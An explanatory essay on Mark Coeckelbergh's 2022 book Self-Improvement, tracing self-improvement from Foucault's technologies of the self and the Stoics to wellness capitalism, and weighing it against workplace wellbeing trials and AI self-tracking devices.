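# Mark Coeckelbergh's Self-Improvement (2022) on AI and technologies of the self

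## What does the book argue, and what does it take from Foucault?

*Self-Improvement: Technologies of the Soul in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is a short philosophy book for general readers about the modern habit of working on oneself and the role capitalism and digital technology play in it. Its author, Mark Coeckelbergh, is a Belgian philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna. He has served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, and his earlier books include *AI Ethics* (2020).

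Columbia University Press published the 152-page book on 19 July 2022 in its No Limits series. Coeckelbergh opens with what he calls the self-improvement imperative and covers its history in chapters 2 and 3. He then discusses the economy (chapter 4), AI and measuring devices (chapter 5) and remedies (chapters 6 and 7). The full text is not openly available, so most of the page-numbered quotations in this report come from published reviews.

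Coeckelbergh's central claim is that "self-improvement is no longer optional; it has become an imperative" (p. 3). Tilleczek (2023) quotes this passage at the start of *Mark Coeckelbergh, Self-Improvement*, a review in *Foucault Studies*. People exhaust themselves at work and at home, and then again on the exercises that were supposed to restore them. Tilleczek adds that they carry on because, in a competitive economy, whoever stops falls behind.

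In a 2023 interview for the American Philosophical Association's blog series *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, Coeckelbergh summed up the book's practical conclusion as "focus less on changing the self and more on changing society". He argues that many troubles people treat as their own failings come from their social surroundings. No individual can remove these causes alone, and the time people spend on themselves leaves less for removing them together. He has nothing against yoga or a better diet, which may help someone cope, but they don't remove the causes.

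Coeckelbergh does not object to the wish to improve oneself. When the host of WGTE's public television programme *Self-Improvement in the Age of AI* asked whether he minded people working on their procrastination or poor concentration, he said no. He called trying to improve yourself a great idea and said he was criticising one particular form of it. Hughes (2023), in *Self-Absorption in the Digital Era*, likewise takes his target to be narcissistic excess. Hughes also notes that Coeckelbergh treats the impulse to improve as one found across cultures and periods, which economies and technologies shape but do not create.

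Coeckelbergh's argument depends heavily on history. If Socrates, a desert monk and a smartwatch owner were all trying to improve themselves, he has to explain what changed between them. He takes most of his tools for doing so from Michel Foucault.

### Foucault's technologies of the self

Foucault (1926–1984) was a French philosopher and historian who became known for studying asylums, prisons and other places where some people manage the conduct of others. Late in life he turned to how people manage themselves. In *Technologies of the Self* (Foucault, 1988), the text of lectures he gave at the University of Vermont in autumn 1982, he distinguished four kinds of "technology", a word he used for techniques generally, not just machines. People use technologies of production to make and transform things, and technologies of sign systems to handle symbols and meanings. Technologies of power direct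 how individuals behave and make them serve someone's ends. With technologies of the self, people work on their own bodies, souls, thoughts and conduct, "by their own means or with the help of others", to reach a better state, such as happiness, wisdom or purity.

The four rarely operate separately. Foucault's example is Marx's *Capital*, where a new technique of production requires workers with new attitudes as well as new skills. He called the contact between the techniques people use to dominate others and those they use to work on themselves "governmentality". The idea is very useful to Coeckelbergh because it covers cases such as an employer recommending a meditation app to overworked staff.

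Foucault's definition of technologies of the self allows for the help of others, and hardly anyone in his examples works alone. Alcibiades has Socrates, the Stoics write letters to their friends, and the monk has a superior. Coeckelbergh builds on this in his later chapters when he argues for a relational self, one that depends on other people and on its surroundings.

Much of the lecture text concerns how the ancient priority of self-care over self-knowledge was reversed. Foucault thought the wider rule in ancient philosophy was to take care of yourself, *epimeleia heautou*, and that self-knowledge followed from that care. A modern reader asked for the main moral rule of ancient philosophy will probably answer "Know yourself", the maxim of the oracle at Delphi. At Delphi the words were practical advice to visitors not to take themselves for gods or, on another reading, to be clear about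 what they were asking. Care meant labour, and Greek writers used the same verb for a farmer tending his fields and a king looking after his city.

Modern Europeans turned the order round, and Foucault offered reasons. Christian morality made renouncing the self a condition of salvation, so that looking after oneself began to seem like a way of escaping the rules. Philosophers from Descartes to Husserl, meanwhile, made knowledge of the thinking subject the first step towards knowing anything else. (The scheme is less tidy up close. Foucault conceded that Plato himself put knowing first, and that the priority of care belongs to the Hellenistic and Roman schools that came after him.)

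Coeckelbergh takes from Foucault both his historical figures and his habit of looking at exercises as well as doctrines. Tilleczek calls chapter 2 the part of the book most clearly indebted to Foucault, with Socrates, the Stoics and the early Christians each supplying a programme of *askesis*, or training. Foucault had paid attention to notebooks and letters, and Coeckelbergh extends that inquiry to the printing press, television and the phone.

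### From Socrates to social media

The history begins with Socrates. According to Amore's (2024) summary of the chapter in *Mark Coeckelbergh, Self-Improvement*, Socrates thought that knowing yourself meant recognising the limits of your reason. Seeing how little you knew gave you a motive to look after your soul and become better. This self-knowledge concerned human nature rather than a unique personality. Coeckelbergh told WGTE that the Greeks wanted to know what humans are, including their weaknesses.

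The ancients also wanted to know the self for a public purpose. In Plato's *Alcibiades I*, as Foucault reads it, Socrates shows Alcibiades, an ambitious young man about to enter politics, that he understands nothing of justice or concord, and tells him to take care of himself first. The soul learns what it is by contemplating the divine, where it also finds the rules for acting justly. Alcibiades will be a good politician only so far as he does this.

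The Stoics, whose school flourished from about 300 BC into the Roman Empire, turned work on the self into a regime by adding physical and mental drills to the maxims. The aim, in Coeckelbergh's words, is "self-control and independence from the external world" (p. 13). He gives a political explanation for the shift. The Greek cities were in decline, people needed something to hold on to, and the self "was their last resort". Foucault describes the drills in more detail. A Stoic imagined exile or torture as already under way to convince himself that it was no real evil. Or he had a tempting meal laid out, gave it to his slaves and ate theirs. Foucault also notes that Socrates considered work on the self a young man's duty, while the later schools made it a lifelong task, like permanent medical treatment with oneself as the doctor.

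Christians kept many of the exercises but changed their purpose. Foucault illustrates this by comparing the Roman Stoic Seneca with John Cassian, who wrote about monastic life in the early fifth century. Seneca reviews his day like an administrator checking the accounts. He treats his faults as errors of method and reminds himself of the rule to do better. Cassian's monk examines his thoughts more than his deeds, looking for a hidden desire even in thoughts that seem innocent. Since he cannot trust himself to find it, he tells every thought to a superior whom he obeys in everything, and so gives up his own will. Other scholars have accused Foucault of exaggerating the contrast, but Weiss (2014), in *Platonism, Christianity, Stoicism*, defends him using the Stoics' own theories of truth.

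Coeckelbergh treats the Christian stage more briefly. In Amore's summary, he presents prayer, meditation and self-examination as continuing the attachment to the self that began in the declining cities, whereas for Foucault the monk confesses in order to be rid of that self. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because a person can be preoccupied with the thing he is trying to renounce. But by stressing the continuity between Stoic and Christian practice, Coeckelbergh obscures the shift to renouncing the self, which is the sharpest break in Foucault's history.

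In Coeckelbergh's account, the Renaissance humanists try to perfect themselves through study and reading, and a machine, Gutenberg's movable-type press, brings books to people who are neither monks nor scholars. Coeckelbergh argues that digital technologies "are continuing the ancient and humanist traditions, albeit in a different medium" (p. 21). He is disagreeing with the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, whom he calls a "pessimistic humanist" and who holds that digital media have ended the culture of the book.

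The claim that digital self-improvement continues older practices has some merit. *Technologies of self-cultivation. How to improve Stoic self-care apps* describes apps that give the user a daily portion of Stoic text to read and meditate on, and the Stoics also valued reading in daily portions. But according to the publisher's description of the book, the old humanist culture "has given way" to AI, social media and big data. Coeckelbergh came close to this view on WGTE when he said that the humanists wanted people to become fully human, whereas the promoters of enhancement treat the human being as not good enough and in need of replacement by something more. The claim of continuity works well for a page of Marcus Aurelius on a phone. It is much harder to apply to the quantified self, because the step counts and sleep scores a person sees have already been interpreted by the device.

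On Coeckelbergh's account, Augustine's *Confessions* concern Augustine and God, but Rousseau's *Confessions*, written in the eighteenth century, concern only Rousseau. Rousseau wants authenticity, to be himself and to show it. (Huck Gutman had already discussed Rousseau's *Confessions* as a technology of the self in a chapter of Martin, Gutman and Hutton's *Technologies of the Self* (1988), the volume that contains Foucault's lectures.) Rousseau also warned of a society in which people live by the opinions of others, and Coeckelbergh applies this description to users who display their uniqueness online, compete over it and never feel good enough. Nietzsche and Sartre later demand that people make themselves without leaning on tradition. Coeckelbergh sees value in that idea too, and blames the self-improvement industry for misusing it.

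Coeckelbergh argues that in the 1960s the hippie counterculture and Silicon Valley's early computer culture produced a generation even more set on perfecting itself. Companies began to sell authenticity, and Publishers Weekly's *Self-Improvement* (2022) quotes the book's line "Authentic selves need authentic products". He also claims that psychotherapy replaced prayer, which Amore suspects is an exaggeration. From the 1970s celebrities began to reveal their private lives on television, and ordinary people followed, most obviously on *The Oprah Winfrey Show*. People now confess on social media, where they tell hundreds of near strangers how they feel and get advice back. In his view, all this helped bring about wellness capitalism, his name for an economy that profits by selling recovery and improvement to exhausted people.

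At the end of his lectures, Foucault argued that from the eighteenth century onwards the human sciences took up the old technique of putting oneself into words but dropped the renunciation of the self. They used the technique to build a new self, which he called "a decisive break". His remark supports the line Coeckelbergh draws from the monastery to the talk show, but only as a history of the technique, because people who post online hope to have a self rather than lose one as the monk did.

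### How well the history holds up

Tilleczek, who likes the book, writes in a footnote that historians may find chapter 2 unsatisfying because it reads "more like a list of self-improvement schools" than an account of how self-improvement arose and developed. This is partly because the chapter covers about two thousand years in sixteen pages (9 to 24 in the table of contents). Coeckelbergh gives some causes, such as the decline of the cities and the invention of printing, but he explains little about why one practice gave way to another, which is where Foucault is strongest. Foucault explains, for example, that Seneca's bookkeeping turned into Cassian's search for hidden desires because the monastery demanded total obedience and unbroken contemplation of God, both of which made a stray thought dangerous. Chapter 3 is better in this respect because Coeckelbergh uses commerce and the mass media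 to explain the changes.

According to Publishers Weekly, Coeckelbergh traces the atomistic view of self-improvement, in which each person works on himself alone, back to the Stoics. Someone could doubt this history and still accept that self-improvement is now compulsory. The history matters more to the claim that the modern obsession with self-improvement has ancient roots, for which the Stoics are the test case.

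Many people read the Stoics that way. In Times Higher Education's *What sorts of books inspired you as a child?*, the cultural historian Anna Katharina Schaffner, who admires them, says they advise attending only to our inner reactions because we can't control external events. Foucault also gives this reading some support. He quotes the Stoic advice to "retire into the self and stay there" and says that in the Hellenistic and Roman period people had to leave politics to take better care of themselves.

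Foucault's details, however, suggest that Stoic withdrawal was preparation for acting in the world. The Stoic withdrew into himself to recall the rules he should act by, not to look for feelings, and then returned to act. Foucault says this training aimed at "access to the reality of this world", whereas the Christian prepared for another one. In one of his main examples, a letter to his teacher Fronto, the young Marcus Aurelius describes a day spent attending his father at a sacrifice, picking grapes and gossiping with his mother on her bed. Marcus later governed an empire. Stoic ethics also included the doctrine of *oikeiosis*, which held that a creature's natural attachment to itself should widen to include family, city and finally humankind. *Foucault Among the Stoics* (Depew 2016) relates this doctrine to what Foucault called counter-conduct, the refusal to be governed in a particular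 way.

Pierre Hadot, the French historian of ancient philosophy whose work on "spiritual exercises" Foucault drew on, thought that even Foucault had made the ancients too self-absorbed. His deepest criticism, in the philosopher Matthew Sharpe's summary, was that ancient philosophers were trying to convert the self and get beyond it, not to refine or beautify it. Testa (2016) similarly reports that, for Hadot, a spiritual exercise always involves something universal that transcends the individual.

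Coeckelbergh seems to agree, at least when pressed. When the host at WGTE suggested that the Stoics had been solipsists and that modern people had come full circle, he answered that the ancient turn inward had kept its connection with the world and the divine, and that today's has lost it. This is a better position than the line about independence from the external world suggests, but it makes modern self-obsession hard to trace back to the Stoics. That leaves him to criticise the "neo-Stoicism" of chapter 4, a modern practice that keeps the exercises but leaves out the universe they were meant to fit people for.

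### Self-care and neoliberalism

The sociologist Daniel Zamora and the political theorist Mitchell Dean have for years raised a different objection, that Foucault's interest in self-care fits well with neoliberalism, the way of governing that extends markets and competition and holds individuals responsible for their own success and welfare. Since Coeckelbergh uses Foucault's vocabulary to argue against neoliberal self-improvement, the objection also bears on his book.

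Zamora and Dean (2018), in *Did Foucault Reinvent His History of Sexuality Through the Prism of Neoliberalism?*, start from the late 1970s, when Foucault had stopped believing in revolution. In 1977 he told a left-wing forum that innovation no longer came through parties, unions and bureaucracies and had become "an individual, moral concern". He was also lecturing on neoliberal economists in those years. On this interpretation, he found in them a way of governing that adjusts people's incentives, leaves their inner lives alone, and makes room for minorities and experiments in living. He learned from ancient Greece and Rome that other kinds of self had existed, and neoliberalism seemed to offer space for inventing new ones. Zamora and Dean object that he helped the left replace class struggle with care of the self, though they do not call him a neoliberal. They also think his call to invent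 our own lives sounds oddly like the economist Gary Becker's view of people as entrepreneurs of themselves.

Dean and Zamora expanded their case in a book, *The Last Man Takes LSD* (2021), and in a newspaper article, *Today, the self is the battlefield of politics. Blame Michel Foucault* (Dean and Zamora, 2021), which traces today's confessional politics to the left's turn from structures to individuals. Bryson (2023), in *The last man takes LSD*, found it convincing that some of Foucault's political positions and personal experiments matched neoliberal policy and culture. Friedrich (2021), in *Mitchell Dean and Daniel Zamora, The Last Man Takes LSD*, thought the book's story too simple. It follows ideas from Becker to Foucault to the left, and hardly anyone in it asks why so many socialists and feminists had their own grievances against the post-war welfare state, which neoliberal politicians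 may simply have taken over. The philosopher Oksala, in *Johanna Oksala on Foucault, Marx and Neoliberal Subjects*, objected that earlier rounds of the dispute attacked Foucault personally and questioned his academic standing. Dal Poz (2016) argues that self-cultivation in Foucault has a political dimension and fits his earlier work on power.

Foucault's lectures support both sides. In them, Socrates tells his judges that by teaching Athenians to attend to themselves he teaches them to attend to the city, but a few centuries later the man who takes care of himself leaves politics. Foucault also did not recommend the Greeks as a model. Zamora and Dean report that he said so at Berkeley, where he also distinguished the ancient practice from the "Californian cult of the self", which seeks to discover a true self.

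Coeckelbergh knows the dispute and, as Tilleczek points out, cites Dean and Zamora's book in his notes. He answers on page 26 that knowing and improving yourself are harmless in themselves but become a problem "when they go together with self-obsession and individualistic competition". Tilleczek infers from this that self-care existed before neoliberalism and could outlast it.

This is enough to answer the claim that self-care is neoliberal by nature, since people practised it for two thousand years before Becker. It is a weaker answer to Zamora and Dean, whose argument is about what happens to politics when work on the self replaces it. Coeckelbergh nearly agrees with them there, and his advice to change society before the self would fit in their essay. His condition also leaves open whether anyone can practise self-care harmlessly today. If competition is what spoils it, that depends on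 whether they are in a position to stop competing.

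## Why does Coeckelbergh call self-improvement a capitalist project?

Coeckelbergh thinks most people cannot stop competing, and chapter 4 is about who makes money from that. On WGTE, he said that industrial capitalists profited from goods and took little interest in people's inner lives. In his account, psychology and later huge collections of personal data gave companies access to people's insecurities and secret desires, and companies learned to sell to those too.

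An example helps explain the argument's four steps. Suppose a laboratory technician leaves a drug company, and the company gives his samples to a colleague instead of replacing him. She now works ten hours a day instead of eight. The longer days wear her out, but competition makes them hard to refuse, because someone else in the laboratory would take the samples and probably the next promotion.

She starts sleeping badly and making mistakes. Her manager talks to her about resilience and time management, but nobody mentions that the laboratory is one person short. Coeckelbergh's second claim is that people like her learn to blame themselves for their exhaustion. In Hughes's summary, capitalism makes individuals responsible for their well-being and convinces them that they are inadequate. Amore adds a commercial reason, that people spend more on improving themselves if they feel inadequate.

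Businesses then sell a remedy. They discovered long ago, Coeckelbergh writes, that tired and anxious people are "fair game" for anything sold as wellness (p. 46). The drug company buys its staff a meditation app and recommends using it for ten minutes every evening. The technician could have spent those ten minutes doing nothing, but Amore explains that in wellness capitalism even relaxing means working on yourself.

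In the last step she feels somewhat better and goes back to the same samples. Coeckelbergh told WGTE that the advice to take care of yourself is really about "being a good worker and a good consumer". Tilleczek compares wellness to food and sleep, which in Marxist theory keep workers fit for another day's work. The laboratory is still one person short, so the exhaustion returns, and the company has a reason to renew the subscription. The book, as quoted in Publishers Weekly, describes a system that "lives on our unhappiness".

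Nobody has to plot this, and the manager may be kind and the app good. But the technician has to accept that the problem lies with her, because otherwise she would ask for a new colleague instead of an app. Coeckelbergh uses Nietzsche to explain why people accept this.

### Self-taming

Friedrich Nietzsche gave his best-known account of taming in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). He argued that the guilty conscience arose when people came to live under laws and a state, could no longer act out their aggressive instincts, and turned them against themselves. He also described a priest who tells suffering people looking for someone to blame that they should blame themselves. They become absorbed in their own sins and stop being a danger to others.

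Coeckelbergh sees something similar in modern "neo-Stoicism", or "the turn inward" (p. 7). In Tilleczek's summary, it can draw people away from politics by shifting their attention from the social order to the self. People tame themselves in this way and regard it as progress. When the technician meditates, for example, she treats her anger about the samples as a thought to notice and let go, and she does not call the union.

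Coeckelbergh said on WGTE that he understands why people turn away from the world when they are living through several crises at once and can hardly influence it alone. But if they turn inward because politics already seems hopeless, meditation may be a result of their withdrawal rather than its cause.

Foucault News (2023) carries the abstract of an article that makes a related argument about wellness facilities. According to the abstract, their fixed schedules and spaces, prescribed exercises and rituals demand a docile body, and the aim is to keep the visitor productive. But this docility is limited, since someone who obeys a yoga teacher in class can still go on strike the next day. To support Coeckelbergh's political claim, researchers would have to find out whether people who take up such practices become less likely to vote, organise or complain. The trials discussed below measured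 stress and mood, but not these behaviours.

### Exploited twice, and then for data

The other strand comes from Karl Marx, who gave exploitation a technical meaning. Workers sell their capacity to work for a wage. Over a day they add more value to the product than they are paid, and the employer keeps the difference, which Marx called surplus value. If the technician adds £300 in an eight-hour day and receives £200, the surplus is £100. If she works ten hours at the same pace for the same £200, she adds £375 and the surplus rises to £175.

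Coeckelbergh says that wellness capitalism "exploits people doubly" (p. 47). It exploits them at work, where they try to improve their performance, and in their free time, when they buy wellness to recover. Tilleczek takes this to be exploitation in Marx's sense, with the surplus going to the owners of capital and technology.

The first half is straightforwardly Marxist, but the second is not. Marx insisted that surplus value comes from production, not from buying and selling. A person who pays £15 for a yoga class normally gets a class worth about £15, and if the studio overcharges her, it gains only what she loses. In Marx's sense, the studio exploits the instructor it employs, not the customer.

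Marx left some room for Coeckelbergh's claim. In the third volume of *Capital*, he discussed lenders and shopkeepers who take back part of the worker's wage, which he called a secondary exploitation alongside the primary one at work. Wellness companies could belong in that group if they sell overpriced or useless products to people who have little choice about buying them. Whether they do depends partly on whether the products work.

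The technician fits even this looser definition badly. She gives up her evenings, but her employer pays for the app as part of the cost of keeping her working, and gets the money back if she takes fewer days off sick. The double exploitation claim applies much better to someone who works a ten-hour day and then pays for a retreat out of her own wages.

What the technician does give the app company is data. This is the third source of profit, and it comes from what Shoshana Zuboff, an American scholar of business and technology, calls surveillance capitalism: making money by collecting data on people's behaviour and selling predictions of it. Hughes describes companies selling one another ever more sophisticated models of who we are. Coeckelbergh's example on WGTE was the heart-rate tracker, which seems to help its owner while the data go to third parties. The technician's app has a record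 of every night she opened it at three in the morning, and a seller of sleeping pills might well pay for that. (Whether the app company may sell it depends on the contract and on local privacy law.)

Tilleczek reports that the book counts data sales as another way of extracting surplus value. Here too a strict Marxist would object, since nobody hired the technician to produce data. Zuboff compares users to a source of raw material rather than to workers, which seems more accurate.

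Coeckelbergh could give up Marx's technical sense of "exploitation" without losing much. In everyday English, to exploit people is to take unfair advantage of their weakness, and the phrase "fair game" suggests that he also has this meaning in mind. A company that profits from people's exhaustion has little reason to want it to end, whether or not Marx would have called that exploitation.

### Is it all self-improvement?

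Hughes, who likes the book, finds it "a little reductive" to tie all of this to self-improvement. Much of what companies want us to buy, such as food and entertainment, appeals to our weaknesses at least as often as to our aspirations. His example is beauty cream, which people buy partly to improve themselves and partly out of vanity. It may not belong in the same category as meditation and exercise.

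He is right about food, although people don't buy snacks to improve themselves. Virtanen, Lallukka and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of workplace interventions for health promotion*, note that food marketing, packaging and display tend to trigger automatic emotional responses that make people eat too much.

Whether products like the beauty cream are counted also affects estimates of the industry's size. WGTE's host put the American self-improvement industry at $11 to $13 billion and the global wellness economy at $4.5 trillion, more than three hundred times as much. The second figure covers the whole world, which explains a small part of the gap, but the rest must come from what people count as wellness.

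Coeckelbergh could reply that the two kinds of selling support each other, because people who eat the crisps become customers for the diet app. That would be a good defence of the claim that companies profit from unhappiness. But self-improvement would then be only one sales pitch among several, and the theory would no longer cover consumer capitalism as a whole. The theory works best for things people buy to become fitter, calmer or more productive, such as the meditation app.

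### Do workplace programmes help?

The fourth step, in which the remedy leaves the causes alone, is the easiest to compare with evidence. In *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions*, William Fleming, a research fellow at Oxford, used survey answers from 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations, which date from 2017 and 2018 according to the NZ Herald. He compared participants in programmes such as mindfulness, resilience training and wellbeing apps with workers who had not taken part. The participants were no better off across several measures of well-being.

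*“More ambition” needed to improve workplace wellbeing, research suggests* (2024), a summary by Fleming's own Wellbeing Research Centre, adds that he looked at eleven practices and that some participants did slightly worse. The centre attributes this to selection, since people who already feel bad are more likely to sign up. Selection is also the study's main weakness, because Fleming compared different people at one point in time. If an app had lifted someone from miserable to average, she would look the same as a colleague who had always been average. He examined this bias in the article, but a survey of this kind cannot rule it out.

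Randomised trials avoid the problem because chance decides who gets the programme. Radin, Vacarro and colleagues (2025) report one very close to the technician's case in *Digital Meditation to Target Employee Stress*. They gave the meditation app Headspace to half of a group of 1,458 moderately stressed employees at a San Francisco medical centre and asked them to use it for ten minutes a day over eight weeks. The others went on a waiting list.

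Average stress scores started at about 21 on a scale from 0 to 40, then fell by 5.8 points in the app group and 1.5 in the waiting-list group. Most of the difference remained after four months. This happened even though people used the app for only about five minutes a day on average, and only 31 of the 728 meditated for the full ten.

The result goes against Coeckelbergh's remark to the Blog of the APA that for all the courses and videos "there is not much improvement", but it fits his account of self-taming fairly well. The app group also came to rate their jobs as less demanding and more rewarding than the waiting list did. Because the groups were randomly assigned, any real changes in workload should have affected both about equally, so the app probably changed how people saw their work. Radin and colleagues suggest that meditators may come to see the demands on them as manageable. Employers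 will welcome this finding, and critics of neo-Stoicism can cite it in support of their view.

On one of their measures, people in the app group became less overcommitted, meaning less inclined to throw themselves into their jobs and feel overwhelmed by them. We would not expect this if meditation only made people more willing workers.

The size of the benefit is also uncertain. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can make any treatment look better than it is. In *An mHealth Intervention Promoting Physical Activity to Reduce Psychological Distress Among Workers*, Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues (2026) tested a Japanese app that tracks physical activity and uses AI to estimate the user's distress. They gave the comparison group a booklet on job stress instead of nothing. Among 793 workers, distress fell by about half a point more in the app group after three months,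 on a scale from 0 to 24. The difference had disappeared by six months.

Virtanen and colleagues surveyed the wider field, covering 88 meta-analyses and 339 effect estimates. They found that mindfulness was the most consistently helpful approach to stress and mental health, but rated none of the evidence as high quality. They also left out programmes that change working conditions, so we can't tell from their review whether the technician would gain more from an app or a new colleague.

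Fleming thinks the new colleague would help more. In HR Magazine's *Individual-level wellbeing strategies aren't working*, he says the best way to improve how people feel at work is to improve their jobs, based on a separate review of earlier research rather than his survey. Good trials of such changes are rare, at least in health care. *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers* found consistent benefits from individual programmes but little high-quality research on organisational ones, despite strong links between burnout and matters such as workload. The evidence from trials is therefore better for the kind of remedy Coeckelbergh calls inadequate than for the kind he prefers, partly because researchers can assign apps at random much more easily than new staff.

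### The link with depression and anxiety

Coeckelbergh also makes a stronger claim. Amore reports that Coeckelbergh, drawing on an analysis by Bryce Gordon, describes rising depression and anxiety as "connected with self-improvement and self-care trends" (p. 49). "Connected" could mean that these trends make people ill, that ill people turn to them for help, or that competition causes both. Only the first reading would make the industry responsible for the distress it treats.

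Butler and Coward (2024) come close to the first reading in *Young People's Self-Making in Neoliberal Capitalism*. They argue that the pressure on young people to make something of themselves in a market society leaves them prone to mental health problems. Their argument is theoretical, however, and does not show how much of the rise in these problems the pressure explains.

The San Francisco trial counts against the simplest version of the claim. Symptoms of depression fell by 2.6 points in the app group and 0.3 on the waiting list, on a scale from 0 to 24. Anxiety fell by 3.1 points in the app group and 0.4 on the waiting list, on a scale from 0 to 21. So a typical self-care product made people less depressed and anxious, at least for eight weeks. But they were doing a short, assigned exercise, and the trial didn't test the effect of feeling for years that one ought to be better.

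Fleming warns in HR Magazine that employees who learn resilience or mindfulness and still feel no better may blame themselves. This repeats Coeckelbergh's second step, with the failed remedy treated as another personal failing. Fleming describes this as a risk but did not measure it. Researchers would have to follow people for years to find out whether it happens often enough to affect rates of depression, and Virtanen and colleagues report that most mindfulness trials stop within twelve weeks of the end of the programme.

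## What do AI and tracking devices change about the self?

Chapter 5 is about the technology that helps companies find people's shortcomings so that they can sell remedies for them. In Tilleczek's summary, tracking devices and AI increasingly take over work that people used to do on themselves. They collect data about a person and compile it into a profile. Coeckelbergh describes them as "ready to tell us who we are, what we want" and how we can improve (p. 55).

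Suppose the laboratory technician, who still sleeps badly, buys a ring that measures her pulse and movements at night. Software uses these to estimate how long and how deeply she slept, compares the result with figures for other women her age, and scores the night 62 out of 100. After a month, it puts her in a category, such as "restless sleeper". Every morning she finds her score on her phone with some advice, such as going to bed by ten.

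The technician only has to wear the tracking ring to get a review of the day, whereas Seneca had to remember his days, judge them and decide what he would do differently.

Coeckelbergh thinks AI and tracking devices change how people understand the self. Humanist readers and writers explored a "dark, mysterious, and complex self" (p. 62), and Rousseau wrote a book exploring his. The owner of a tracking device can say instead, "I am many numbers" (p. 63). On WGTE, Coeckelbergh said that people come to see themselves as producers of data and as "a collection of statistics".

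Some people see this as progress. In 2007 Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly founded Quantified Self, a network for people who track things such as their diet, sleep and mood, with the motto "self-knowledge through numbers". In *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler explains the appeal with fellow philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea that people enjoy the moment when something suddenly makes sense, and then tend to stop asking questions. A number can produce that feeling even when people understand little. A score of 62 makes the question of who you are look settled, while Socrates thought that knowing yourself meant seeing how little you knew.

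Few owners of a sleep tracker would agree that they are numbers, and someone can know her resting heart rate and still keep a diary, so Coeckelbergh needs the further claim that the numbers push out other ways of knowing oneself. Osler makes a careful version of this claim. She worries that qualities nobody can easily measure, such as kindness, patience and bravery, will matter less in how people think about themselves. She supports this with examples rather than measurements. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, notes that in earlier studies fitness and mood trackers often produced anxiety and self-criticism. So the numbers seem to affect how people feel about themselves, but people may still understand themselves in other ways.

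### What the sleep score leaves out

The score leaves out why the technician is awake. At three in the morning she is wondering whether she mislabelled a batch, because she is doing part of another person's job. The ring can't detect this, and the advice to go to bed by ten treats her bedtime as the cause of her tiredness. Osler sees the same problem in public health. When a government encourages citizens to count steps and calories, as she thinks Britain's Tackling Obesity campaign did, it makes people responsible for their own health and reduces the pressure for policies that would address the social and economic causes of poor health.

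Manufacturers also tend to measure whatever is easy to measure. Osler notes that fitness apps count steps because phones can do so fairly accurately, and that steps then become a proxy for fitness.

A target can do more damage than a bad measurement. The technician bought the ring because she wanted to wake up rested, but a few weeks later she wants a score above 80. She notices that late meals lower it, so she stops having dinner with her sister on Thursdays. Her score rises to 81, which pleases her, and she may not ask whether she feels any better. Osler, again following Nguyen, gives the example of someone who starts using the language app Duolingo to learn French and ends up working for praise from its cartoon bird.

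People may also trust the data over their own experience. Osler observes that someone who calls himself a bad sleeper is likely to be asked how many hours his Fitbit shows. That can be a fair question, since people do misjudge their sleep. But if the technician wakes up exhausted, a sleep score of 85 is no use to her, because she wanted to feel rested.

Tracking can also give people more authority over their own bodies. Osler describes women who used apps such as Endo Empowered to record their symptoms, which helped them and their doctors diagnose endometriosis, a condition that doctors often miss. A woman whose doctor doubts her can show him months of entries. She chose the aim herself and can stop once she has the diagnosis, whereas the technician has no similar point at which to stop improving her sleep.

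Mood records may help in a similar way. Osler draws on the philosopher Anna Bortolan to suggest that someone who is depressed could look back and see that earlier low periods lifted after a few weeks. Osler adds that a person with years of gloomy records might instead find it harder to start thinking of herself as happy.

It is less clear whether activity trackers make people in general feel better. The Japanese physical activity tracking app described earlier had only a small, short-lived effect on distress.

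The endometriosis case shows that Coeckelbergh was too grudging when he said such devices seem helpful "at first sight". The diagnosis is a real benefit even if the app company also profits from the data, and a woman could reasonably accept that exchange.

### Does AI know us better than we know ourselves?

People who sell these systems, and some who fear them, often say that AI knows us better than we know ourselves. The claim could mean that AI predicts our behaviour better than we can, or that it understands us better than we do.

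Suppose the ring's software finds that the technician wakes at three whenever she has stayed at the laboratory past six. She had never noticed this pattern, so the software can now predict her bad nights better than she can. That seems to be knowledge about her, but a friend who wanted to understand her would ask why she stays. Perhaps she is afraid of losing the promotion, or her parents taught her never to leave a job half done. She may be wrong about her own reasons, but understanding her still means knowing what matters to her and how it fits with the rest of her life, and little of that can be inferred from her pulse.

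Coeckelbergh seems to accept that AI can make predictions about us, but not that it provides understanding. According to Hughes, he accepts that we can learn things about ourselves from AI that we would not otherwise know. On WGTE, though, he said that people with all this data do not really know themselves and have only "patterns in data". He recommended returning to an older quest for self-knowledge, through sources such as books and indigenous traditions.

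But prediction is enough to give a company power over someone. A seller of sleeping pills needs to know when the technician will be awake, but it doesn't need to know the story about her parents.

The French philosopher Paul Ricœur distinguished the traits that stay the same in a person over time from her ability to keep promises and answer for what she has done. Kvietkute and Ness (2025) use this distinction in *Encountering Generative AI*, an interview study discussed below, and it helps to explain what prediction misses. A profile can capture the traits. But suppose the technician promises her sister to be home by seven every Thursday. Based on the past six months, the software would predict that she is unlikely to manage it, and it might be right. Her promise was a commitment rather than a forecast, though, so the poor odds don't excuse her from keeping it.

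A prediction about someone can also help make itself true. Osler imagines that TikTok records her watching a few pottery videos and shows her more, until a passing interest becomes part of who she thinks she is. Spotify sorts its listeners into types such as "The Early Adopter". Osler has called the effect "narrative railroading", and if she is right, software may predict people well partly because it has made them more predictable.

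Coeckelbergh has returned to this subject since the book. The University of Vienna's *Publications* page lists a March 2026 piece by Macaulay and Coeckelbergh in AGI Ethics News. According to its title, "Agentic AGI will create a cage for identity" unless designers leave room for people to be unpredictable. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and "agentic" AGI acts on its own.

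AI agents could create such a cage. TikTok can only offer the pottery video, and the user still decides whether to watch it. An agent that booked the technician's holidays and answered her messages could use her profile to act for her without waiting for her. She would then have fewer occasions to do something out of character.

### From improvement to enhancement

Coeckelbergh also discusses enhancement technologies, which would change people directly. Enhancement usually means using drugs, implants or other technology to raise someone's abilities beyond what health requires. On WGTE, he said that people used to apply technology to nature and now apply it to the human mind. He regards this as an extreme form of the idea in Nietzsche and Sartre that people have to make themselves, and he called the technological version "impoverished".

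Hughes nevertheless reads the book as embracing "the utility and inevitability" of enhancement technologies. He says it describes proposals to make people more moral with drugs or AI advisers. He adds that people exploring consciousness will get new tools such as virtual reality and brain-machine interfaces.

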